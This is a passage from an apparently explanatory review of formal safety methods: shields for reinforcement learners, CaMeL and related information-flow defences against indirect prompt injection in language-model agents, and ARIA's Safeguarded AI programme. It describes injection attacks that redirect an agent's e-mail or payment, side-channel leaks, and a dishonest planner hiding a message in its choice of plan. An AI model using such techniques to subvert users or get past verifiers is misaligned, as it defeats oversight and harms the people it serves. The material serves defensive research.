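Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on learners that used tables and learners that used neural networks. In two small grid worlds, a robot with tabular Q-learning had to visit regions in order without hitting walls or a moving opponent and, in one of them, without lingering on a bomb. The shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to compute. In the larger grid, only the robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties found the best path. With a shield, a simulated car controlled by a deep Q-network never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a network that received only screen images controlled a submarine, and the shield enforced two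 rules about when to surface. The shielded submarine never broke the rules and scored about the same as the unshielded one. But this shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need sensors for these, and the guarantee would depend on their accuracy.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Shields of this kind need a finite game, but many robots have continuous speeds and positions. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues covers both cases with a single function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if a verification method has shown action a to be safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues screened 620 papers, found 47 that give hard guarantees of this kind, and sorted them by what happens to a rejected action.

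*Masking* removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses, as a preemptive shield does. *Replacement* substitutes a safe action, either drawn at random from the safe ones or supplied by a fixed fail-safe controller. *Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the one requested:

minimise dist(a, b) over all actions b with φ(s, b) = 1

If the learner requests speed 5 at d = 10 and v = 4, random replacement picks 3 or 4, a fail-safe controller that always brakes picks 3, and projection picks 4.

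Designers often base projection on a *control barrier function*, a smooth function h of the state that is at least 0 on a safe set and negative everywhere else. The filter allows only actions that keep h from falling too fast as it approaches 0. Another kind of filter searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. It carries out the first action and searches again at the next step. If a search fails, it continues with the last sequence that worked.

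Krasowski and colleagues compared the three families on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane. They used five learners, all based on neural networks: TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds. For the drone, they first computed a set of states in which some action always keeps the drone inside the set despite random pushes of bounded size. This set plays the same role as W.

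No filtered learner violated the specification, while the unfiltered learners kept violating it during training even after their performance had levelled off. The table gives results for three of the learners flying the drone after training. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the replacement and projection columns are for learners that received a penalty whenever the filter changed an action.

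| Learner | Violation rate, no filter | Reward, no filter | Reward, random replacement | Reward, projection | Reward, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.28 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.21 | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.24 | −0.25 |

The filters greatly improved the two learners that otherwise failed. PPO with discrete actions had already learned to fly safely, and two of the three filters lowered its reward. Replacement performed best on average across all five learners, although it is the simplest to build for continuous actions.

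Projection had two practical problems. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, and the closest safe action tends to lie on the edge of what is safe. For example, projection lets the vehicle at d = 10 keep speed 4, after which it has to brake. Krasowski and colleagues' masking for continuous actions was limited because it approximates the safe actions by a box centred in the full range of actions.

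The choice of training data also mattered. When continuous PPO learned from the substituted actions as if they were its own, random replacement still changed 86% of its actions after training, compared with 10% with the penalty. PPO assumes that its data come from its current policy, which is not true of substituted actions. So a filter that is equally safe for every learner may be much less useful for some.

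The theorem predicts the zero violation rates, because the simulator drew the random pushes from the same bounded set that the safety calculation assumed. The experiments therefore support the claim that the filters work as designed, but do not test what happens when the model is wrong.

### When the brakes are weaker than the model

Suppose the vehicle's brakes are worn and reduce its speed by only 0.5 per step, while the shield's model still uses 1. At d = 10 and v = 4, the shield allows speed 4, and the vehicle moves to d = 6. The shield then requires speed 3, but the worn brakes slow the vehicle only to 3.5, which leaves it 2.5 units from the wall. Full braking in the next step reduces the speed only to 3, so the vehicle hits the wall.

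The shield's decision at d = 10 was not the cause of the crash. With the worn brakes, the stopping distance from speed v′ is

v′ + (v′ − 0.5) + … + 0.5 = v′(v′ + 0.5)

Even if the vehicle had begun braking at d = 10, its first move would have been at speed 3.5, which requires 3.5 × 4 = 14 units. So it was already outside the true winning region, although the shield's calculation placed it inside.

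A designer can let the environment choose any braking strength between 0.5 and 1 at each step. The resulting shield is safe with both good and worn brakes, but the minimum d at which it allows speed 4 rises from 10 to 18. If the designer widens the range to include brakes that do not work at all, no moving vehicle is in the winning region at any distance, and the shield allows only standing still.

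### Shields with a risk budget

For many tasks, requiring that a violation never happen is too strict, because every useful action carries some risk. A *probabilistic shield* keeps the total probability of a violation at or below a set limit. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives such a guarantee for finite MDPs, both during learning and afterwards. It avoids the linear programming that earlier strict methods used, which scales poorly. But the designer must know the probabilities that matter for safety.

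Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this requirement "seldom met in practice" and replace each exact probability with a set of possible values. Their shield carries a budget y, the probability of violation that it may still risk, which starts at no more than p. Let β(s) be an upper bound on the probability of violation from state s under the safest policy and the worst probabilities in the sets. When the learner chooses an action, it also assigns a budget v(s′) to each possible next state, and v(s′) must be at least β(s′). The shield accepts the choice only if

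worst-case expected value of v(s′) ≤ y

The learner may also randomise between actions, in which case the shield averages their worst-case values.

The proof begins with a state in which the specification has failed. Such a state has β = 1, so its budget must also be 1. The probability of having failed by step t is therefore at most the expected budget at step t. That expectation never rises, whichever permitted options the learner chooses, so it is at most p.

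Suppose p = 0.05 and the vehicle can take a short road that may be icy or a long road with no risk. On ice, even the safest driving leads to a crash with probability 0.3. If ice is present on exactly 10% of days, the short road carries a risk of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is below p, so the shield allows it. Suppose instead that the 10% is an estimate from 100 recorded days. The two-sided Hoeffding inequality with an error probability of 5% gives a margin of sqrt(ln(40)/200), or about 0.136. Ice might then occur on up to 23.6% of days, which raises the worst-case risk to about 0.071. The shield now allows the learner to take the short road only at random, about 70% of the time. With 1,000 recorded days, the margin shrinks to about 0.043 and the worst-case risk to 0.043, so the shield again allows the short road every time.

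The guarantee now has two sources of error. The interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true frequency of ice, and if it contains the true frequency, the chance of a crash is at most 5%. The overall chance of a crash is therefore at most 10%. With many unknown probabilities, the designer would have to divide the 5% allowed for interval errors among them, as with the 100 cart policies.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for all the probabilities in the sets. An earlier method for intervals was safe but blocked more than necessary. In their experiments, the new shields kept the learner safe in unknown MDPs and rewards rose with the number of samples, while a state-of-the-art shield that treated estimates as exact could violate the specification. The environment may have infinitely many states, as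 long as the shield tracks only finitely many safety-relevant categories.

### What to do without an accurate model

Shields seem to work best in well-understood systems, where they are least needed. Engineers know a great deal about pendulums and water tanks but far less about a crowded hospital ward or a new kind of machine, so a hard guarantee may not be possible there. Shields also become harder to build as systems grow. One of the continuous methods that Krasowski and colleagues review becomes impractical beyond four state variables, and the computation needed to build an automaton for a finite shield can grow exponentially with the number of states.

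Alshiekh and colleagues reply that a filter can't avoid needing some model. If an action's safety depends on the state of the environment, the filter needs information about that dependence to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. The model can still be much simpler than the environment, because it has to cover only what affects the specification. The *Seaquest* shield ignored almost everything on the screen, and the vehicle's shield needs two numbers and a braking rate, however complicated the route.

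Engineers can also use conformance checking, which compares a model with recorded behaviour and widens its error bounds until it covers every recording. This can show that a model is too narrow, but it cannot rule out behaviour that nobody has recorded. The statistical method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has a similar limit. It needs samples from earlier operation or a simulator before the shield can protect anyone. If the samples come from a summer without ice, the intervals will be narrow but wrong for icy conditions.

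Fulton and Platzer, whose work Krasowski and colleagues review, add a monitor that checks during operation whether each observed change agrees with the model. They also allow several candidate models, at least one of which must be correct. The monitor would detect the worn brakes the first time the vehicle slowed down. At d = 6, that would be too late to stop, but a brief brake test at d = 40 would leave enough room. Monitoring helps most when the system can check its assumptions well before it depends on them.

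Other methods replace the model of the transitions with different assumptions. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) guarantees safety with high probability over a whole episode, even when the dynamics are unknown and random and the learner finds out only whether each action was safe. The guarantee assumes that safety depends on known features in a known mathematical form, that similar situations have similar features, and that the designer has a conservative policy, such as driving at a low constant speed, under which the state changes only slightly per step. Wachi et al. reject the stronger assumption, common in earlier work, that a safe action is known in every state, because even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action one metre from a brick wall at 100 km/h.

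*ProSh* (2025) relies on a learned "backup critic" to estimate how risky an action is. Its formal guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. The main learner can still propose any action, but the safety mechanism itself contains a learned part whose errors must be bounded.

These replies are most convincing for physical systems with a few measurable quantities and known limits. Kochdumper and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, tested a projection filter in simulation and on a small physical race car. An assistant that reads e-mail and runs programs has no obvious equivalent of distance and braking rate. A shield for it would need either a far broader world model or a specification that restricts what the assistant can access, so that the shield doesn't have to predict the effects of its actions.

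## Restricting what a language-model agent can do with untrusted data

The designer of an assistant that reads e-mail and runs programs can limit which data each action may use. The main danger is *indirect prompt injection*, in which a stranger puts instructions in content such as a web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the contents of e-mails, web pages and files as one stream of text. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, or add a filter that looks for them, but both defences depend on a model recognising the instructions correctly.

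*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, introduced CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Its protection comes from ordinary program code between the language model and its *tools*, the functions that let an agent send an e-mail or read a file.

### Two models and an interpreter

The design builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split the agent into two models. A *planning model* receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never any untrusted text. A *reading model* processes the untrusted text and returns values, such as a date or a summary, but cannot call tools. Willison later described the CaMeL paper as the first he had seen with a credible solution to some of the problems of prompt injection.

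The split alone does not protect the data. A misled reading model can return the wrong address, and the agent will then send a harmless e-mail to the wrong person. In CaMeL, the planning model therefore writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an *interpreter* runs the program and labels every value in it. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, a label records the value's sources and the people who may read it. If the program computes a value c from a and b, then

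sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

A summary of two files, one open to Ana and Tom and the other to Ana and Raj, is therefore open only to Ana.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's *security rule*, a Python function written in advance. (The papers call this rule a policy, but it is unrelated to a learner's policy.) The function takes the requested call, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

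### One request, step by step

Suppose a user writes, "Send the March budget to the address Ana gave in Monday's meeting notes." The planning model might produce this program:

```
notes   = read_file("Monday meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Find Ana's e-mail address", notes)
budget  = read_file("March budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

The planning model has not received the notes or the address. When the interpreter runs the second line, the reading model extracts the address, and the interpreter labels it as coming from the notes. The third line produces a document that only the user, Ana and Tom may read.

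The important check comes just before `send_email`. Suppose the rule allows the call if the user typed the recipient's address, or if the recipient is already allowed to read everything in the message. The address came from a file, so the first condition fails. But Ana is allowed to read the budget, so the second condition holds and the e-mail is sent.

Suppose someone has altered the notes so that they give an outsider's address. The program is still the same four lines. The reading model returns the outsider's address, but the rule does not permit the outsider to read the budget, so the interpreter refuses the call. If the altered notes give Tom's address instead, the rule allows the call because Tom is entitled to read the budget, and the budget goes to him even though the user wanted it to go to Ana.

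### What the guarantee covers

The first part of the guarantee concerns control flow, meaning which tools the agent calls and in what order. Let u be the user's request, d the tool descriptions and x all the untrusted data. The planning model computes

program = plan(u, d)

Because x is not an argument of this function, nothing in x can change the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property *control-flow integrity*. Untrusted data may still determine which branch runs, but it cannot add one.

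The second part concerns data flow. Only the interpreter can call a tool, and it does so only after the tool's rule has returned "allow". Every call therefore satisfies the tool's rule, given the labels on its arguments.

In the general form of a learner-independent guarantee, the class 𝓛 contains every pair of models that can fill the two roles, however badly. The assumptions A are that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, that tools label their outputs correctly, and that the interpreter has no errors. The first assumption can fail if the user pastes a stranger's text into the request.

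The guarantee is only as good as the rules, and a rule that allows every recipient gives no protection. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a comment from a security company, Tallam and Miller (2025) point out that a large organisation may have hundreds of tools, each with its own rule, and that such collections of rules tend to become inconsistent.

Misleading content can also do harm without breaking a rule, as in the example where the budget went to Tom. If a file contains a false sales figure, the reading model's summary may repeat it. A summary can also repeat an instruction that the user then carries out by hand, which leaves the interpreter no tool call to check.

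*Side channels* reveal information indirectly. How many times a loop runs, how long a program takes, or whether an error occurs may depend on a secret. Tallam and Miller recommend capping such loops, returning errors in the same form as results, and padding running times to a fixed length.

When a rule denies a call, the system can ask the user to approve it. People who receive many such requests start approving them without reading them, which removes the protection for those calls. Tallam and Miller propose letting read-only actions on open data through after a basic check, asking for a light confirmation when untrusted data affects changes within the user's own files, and keeping the full checks for payments and outgoing e-mail. This reduces the number of requests, but someone has to sort the tools into these categories correctly.

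### From a design argument to a proof

The data-flow argument assumes that the interpreter's labels are correct. CaMeL's developers did not prove this, but called formalisation a "crucial direction" for later work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examined the interpreter and found gaps.

One gap involves code that does not run. Suppose a program sets a flag to "high", then changes it to "low" only if a secret bank balance is below some limit. If the balance is at or above the limit, the interpreter skips the change and never marks the flag as secret. The flag still reads "high", which reveals that the balance is at or above the limit. Computer scientists have known of this problem for decades.

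Another gap lies outside the interpreter. If a program fails, CaMeL has the planning model write a new one and gives it a censored error message. The message may still depend on x, so x can influence the next program. Whether a rule blocked the last attempt also reveals information, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value has a label and every step of computation updates it. They proved a form of *noninterference*: if two inputs differ only in data that an observer is not allowed to see, the observer sees the same distribution of results from both, except that one run may fail to finish. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and the verified interpreter is the same code that calls the language model. The proof assumes only that the model produces text according to some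 probability distribution, so the theorem covers every model, including one that writes and runs its own code.

The Randori agent avoids the problem with retries by having its planning model test and repair the program on artificial data. The program runs on real data only once the model has finished revising it. The planning model may also *endorse* an untrusted value, marking it as acceptable for a particular use. Without endorsement, the agent could never pay a bill whose account number is in a file. But an endorsed value passes the later checks on trustworthiness, so careless endorsement can remove much of the protection against altered data. The theorem still guarantees that endorsement cannot leak secrets.

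### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these systems use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with simulated workplaces, bank accounts, chat channels and travel bookings. Its original version has 97 harmless tasks and 629 security cases whose data includes planted instructions.

CaMeL's completion rates vary widely with the version, the model and the team testing it. Tallam and Miller's comment, first published in May 2025, gives 67% for the version of the CaMeL paper available then. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they compared its published figures for GPT-4o with their own undefended runs. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, used an adapted copy of CaMeL's released code. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with the security rules on and off.

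| Run | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence (Bhagwatkar and colleagues) | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o, CaMeL, published figures | 53.6% | 0% |
| CaMeL, adapted code (*SecureClaw*) | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| GPT-5.2, banking, CaMeL without rules (Garby and colleagues) | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, banking, CaMeL with rules (Garby and colleagues) | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |

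When the data contained planted instructions, GPT-4o without defenses completed 50.0% of the tasks, slightly fewer than the published 54.5% for CaMeL. But in the banking runs with GPT-5.2, turning on CaMeL's rules lowered the completion rate under attack from 71.1% to 30%.

CaMeL also uses more tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' table for GPT-4o, the median task used 3,643 input and 585 output tokens with CaMeL, compared with 2,004 and 271 without a defence. These are about 1.8 and 2.2 times as many, although the paper's text gives 2.82 and 2.73. The averages rose more, by factors of 3.6 and 6.1, because some tasks needed far more tokens than the median.

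In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking runs, the attacker needs a tool call that would not normally appear in the program for the user's task, so the split between the two models should be enough to stop the attack. In the other 47, the program may already contain the call, and only the rules can reliably stop the attack. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs across two models with the rules off and in none of 588 with them on, but the agents completed only about half as many harmless tasks with the rules on. Randori completed 75% of the harmless tasks with GPT-5.2, and its defense failed in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and someone had changed the file.

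An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is weak evidence of security. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reached zero with a much simpler defence, a language model that removes suspicious text from tool outputs, and the agent completed 74.1% of the harmless tasks. They then designed stronger attacks, some of which got past the filter. No theorem guarantees the filter's security, so its record on known attacks is the only evidence for it. The evidence for CaMeL's security comes mainly from its design, and AgentDojo is better for measuring how much less useful CaMeL makes the agent.

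### Extending the design

CaMeL's rules apply to one tool call at a time while the program runs, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it starts. Their software turns the program into a finite-state machine, like the automaton behind a shield, and searches every path for a violation. For example, a security team might require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If some path lacks the approval step, the software returns that path and the planning model can repair the program. The machine allows any number of loop repetitions, so the check may reject a safe program.

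Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents give each other work. Suppose a coordinating agent reads a database and passes the result to an e-mail agent as part of a written instruction. The e-mail agent treats this instruction as the user's request u, so u now contains x, and the agent's program may depend on untrusted data. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted tool, provided that users can ask agents to pass results along. They propose giving each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the planning model never receives the data input. The first agent's program then depends only on the user, and by induction so does the program of every agent below it.

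They tested this without security rules on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with the two inputs. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the attacks may just have been too weak for it.

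Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planning model write a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs average about 40 branches, versus about 4 on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the large commercial models kept up to 57% of their usual performance.

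Control-flow integrity still holds, but a misleading image can make the agent take the wrong branch. Security rules do little to prevent this, because "click at this point" has no fixed meaning that a rule could check. Foerster and colleagues compare the screenshot with the page's underlying code and ask a second model for confirmation. Both checks can fail, so this part of the protection is probabilistic.

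### Replacing the model

A developer can replace either model without redoing the argument, because the argument does not depend on how either model works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the model as a function that takes messages and tool descriptions and returns a reply or a tool call. The paper's system, Microsoft's FIDES, chooses one action at a time and hides untrusted results from the planning model when necessary. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo.

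A more capable model can make such a system more useful without weakening the rules. With the rules enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without rules lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the model had to write the program before seeing the data, and better planning can reduce such failures.

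Better planning cannot help when the rules forbid what the user wants. If the user asks the agent to pay the account named in a file, and a rule forbids payments to accounts that come from files, no program can make the payment and follow the rule. In the banking tests with rules on, GPT-5.2 and the smaller model MiMo-v2.5 each completed 18 of 48 runs.

A cleverer planning model can also make control-flow integrity less valuable. In one banking task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. In two runs without rules, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The untrusted text added no branch, so control-flow integrity held, but the attack still succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues add that more strategic agents may pass information in ways that the usual methods for closing side channels miss.

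Control-flow integrity also assumes that the planning model is trying to do what the user asked. If a replacement model had harmful aims, it could write a harmful program even without seeing any untrusted text. The security rules would still apply to every call, but they are written mainly to stop outsiders. A rule that lets the user's agent delete the user's files would let this model delete them too.

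## Proofs checked against a world model

CaMeL's rules limit which tools an agent may call, but a permitted call can still have bad results. Proving anything about results requires a world model, a description of how the world responds to the agent's actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework in which an AI system's plans are carried out only if there is a proof that, according to that model, they meet a safety specification. A shield is a narrow version of this idea that uses a small game as its world model.

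### The three parts and their grades

The framework has a world model m, a safety specification ψ and a *verifier* V, the program that checks a policy π. In the paper's formal definition:

m(s, a) = a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation

ψ(π, m) = a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident

V(π, m) = a range for that number

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the range lies within permitted limits. The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties can't be assigned probabilities. For example, a hospital pharmacy may have no basis for estimating the probability of each level of demand tomorrow. Its model can then allow every level from 0 to 10 units, and the proof must hold for all of them. The definition also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The specification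 should express the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Grade | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitive judgements by a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
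| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
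| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Grades 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Grade 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
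| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Grade 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier of grade 8 or above. One system can mix grades, for example by using a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

The framework makes no assumptions about how developers produced the AI, so the class 𝓛 contains anything that can submit a plan or a policy. Each certificate covers only what the verifier checked, so a retrained network needs a new certificate, but the verifier can stay the same.

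### One plan from proposal to fallback

Suppose an AI system plans a pharmacy's orders of a drug. According to the world model, patients need at most 10 units a day, and each night's delivery fails with probability at most 0.1, whatever happened on earlier nights. The specification allows at most a 1% chance of running out because of failed deliveries over the next seven nights.

The system first proposes ordering enough each evening to start the next day with 20 units. Two failed deliveries in a row could then empty the shelves. In the worst case the model allows, the chance of this within seven nights is about 5.4%, so no valid certificate exists and the verifier rejects the plan.

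The system then proposes 30 units, which can run out only after three failures in a row. With the plan it submits a *certificate*, a mathematical object that proves the required property. Here the certificate is a formula h(k, n) for an upper bound on the risk when the last k deliveries have failed and n nights remain:

h(0, n) = 0.001n

h(1, n) = 0.01 + 0.001n

h(2, n) = 0.1 + 0.001n

h(3, n) = 1

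The checker confirms that this bound never rises on average. For each k from 0 to 2, each n from 1 to 7, and a failure probability q of 0 or 0.1, it tests whether

h(k, n) ≥ q · h(k + 1, n − 1) + (1 − q) · h(0, n − 1)

This makes 42 inequalities. Values of q between 0 and 0.1 need no separate test, because the right-hand side is linear in q. At the start, with k = 0, n = 7 and q = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.016 + 0.9 × 0.006 = 0.007, which equals h(0, 7). The bound h works like the risk budget of a probabilistic shield, so the chance of a stock-out is at most the starting value of h, 0.7%. The verifier accepts the plan even though the true worst case in the model is lower, about 0.46%, because a certificate doesn't have to be exact.

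This check does not depend on where the plan or the formula came from. Finding a suitable h may take ingenuity, a large neural network or a lucky guess, but checking it takes only arithmetic. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check formal proofs, so people need to understand those lines but not the AI or its proof. Engineers can also prove that the checker itself is correct, as they have already done for larger programs such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system.

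A dishonest planner still has some influence, because it can choose among all the plans that pass. It could use that choice to send a hidden message, for example by ordering 31 units instead of 30. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, has suggested also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. If the pharmacy asks for the smallest stock level that meets the limit, the only correct answer is 30. The planner can then only give that answer or decline, so its response conveys at most one bit.

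If delivery drivers go on strike, failures on successive nights are no longer independent, so the certificate no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the world model during operation, as Fulton and Platzer do, and having a trustworthy backup that takes over if the model is wrong. Simply switching the AI off may be dangerous, as it would be for the controller of a moving car. Under the model, the chance that deliveries fail on both of any two given nights is no more than 1%, so the monitor could treat two failures in a row as a warning. The pharmacy would then have 10 units left, enough for one day, and a pharmacist could send for an emergency courier. This works only if the courier can arrive within a day, another assumption that somebody has to check.

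The paper also gives a simple formula for errors in the model. If a plan provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the plan meets the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. With ε = 0.001, this is 99.3% for seven steps but only about 37% for a thousand. In the pharmacy, an error rate of 0.001 per night would add about 0.7 percentage points to the certified risk of 0.7%, and the total would exceed the 1% limit. The proof provides no value for ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

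Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest certifying a system for a limited time, then moving it to a safe mode unless it passes again. Weekly renewal lets the pharmacy correct its model, but over 52 weeks the certificates still allow a total risk of up to about 36%.

### Stronger proposals

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the framework, had already argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are "the only path to controllable AGI". Their proposal, as Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, starts with hardware, because attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of chips. Engineers would build sensors, memory and processors with proofs based on physics, including a proof that any tampering will be detected. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Possible products include DNA synthesisers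 that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Where possible, verified code would replace neural networks.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark concluded that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

The joint paper makes a weaker claim. It says there may be other routes to a quantitative guarantee, such as extracting an understandable policy from a neural network and proving things about that policy. But it argues that a world model may be easier to understand than a policy. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

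David Dalrymple, known as davidad, proposed keeping the most powerful AI in a secure facility and using it to produce narrower systems, each with a proof for its own setting. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, backed the plan with £59 million and describes it in *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025). An earlier ARIA document, *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024), acknowledges that formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible. The guarantee would therefore cover a product such as a power grid controller, but not the general system that designed it, which would have to be contained.

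### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. It originally had three parts: a toolkit for writing models and checking proofs, £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, and applications.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects for the toolkit. Together they are to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. One project, at the University of Birmingham, studies *supermartingale* certificates, which are functions like h that never rise on average. Vanessa Kosoy led another, on learning theory, which ARIA now lists as closed. Nine teams across the UK received funding for the applications part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

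In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme and moved the money to the toolkit. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon appear without its help.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. A verifier in front of one powerful model cannot protect anyone from a similar model that people can use without the verifier. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026,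 also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on using verifiers as gatekeepers had become less likely.

ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A further call is open and offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate partner attacks what they build. The projects will test how far AI can extend formal proof in software, but not whether a verifier can safely connect a powerful AI to the physical world, which was the more ambitious part of the original plan.

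### Can anyone write the world model?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees.

Ammann replies, much as Alshiekh and colleagues do for shields, that a model can be accurate without being exact. The pharmacy's model, for example, gives only an upper limit on what patients will need, 10 units a day. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behaviour the same way, by listing what people might do and requiring a proof that covers every possibility.

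This reply is convincing when a cautious limit still allows useful plans. If an epidemic could raise demand to 100 units a day, the pharmacy can store 300 units. But a cautious model of how people might respond to an AI's advice would have to allow for almost any response, including disastrous ones, so very little advice would pass, just as a shield that allows for complete brake failure permits only standing still.

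Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans. They reason that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, people should be able to build sufficiently accurate world models. However, the AI's knowledge might exist only in the weights of a neural network, which would make it a grade 1 model that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an AGI, and that accuracy may conflict with interpretability. An AI could also cause serious harm with an unreliable plan.

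Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and these are at least explicit in a world model. A regulator could see the pharmacy's assumption that delivery failures are independent and ask about strikes. This is an advantage over a safety claim based on an unexplained test score. But a written assumption can still be false, and the word "guaranteed" may lead people to forget about it.

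Much of the disagreement comes from switching between two kinds of system. Defenders can cite aircraft controllers to show that the method is feasible and general AI to show that it is urgently needed. But success with aircraft controllers is weak evidence that the method would work for general AI, for the same reason that shields suit water tanks better than e-mail assistants.

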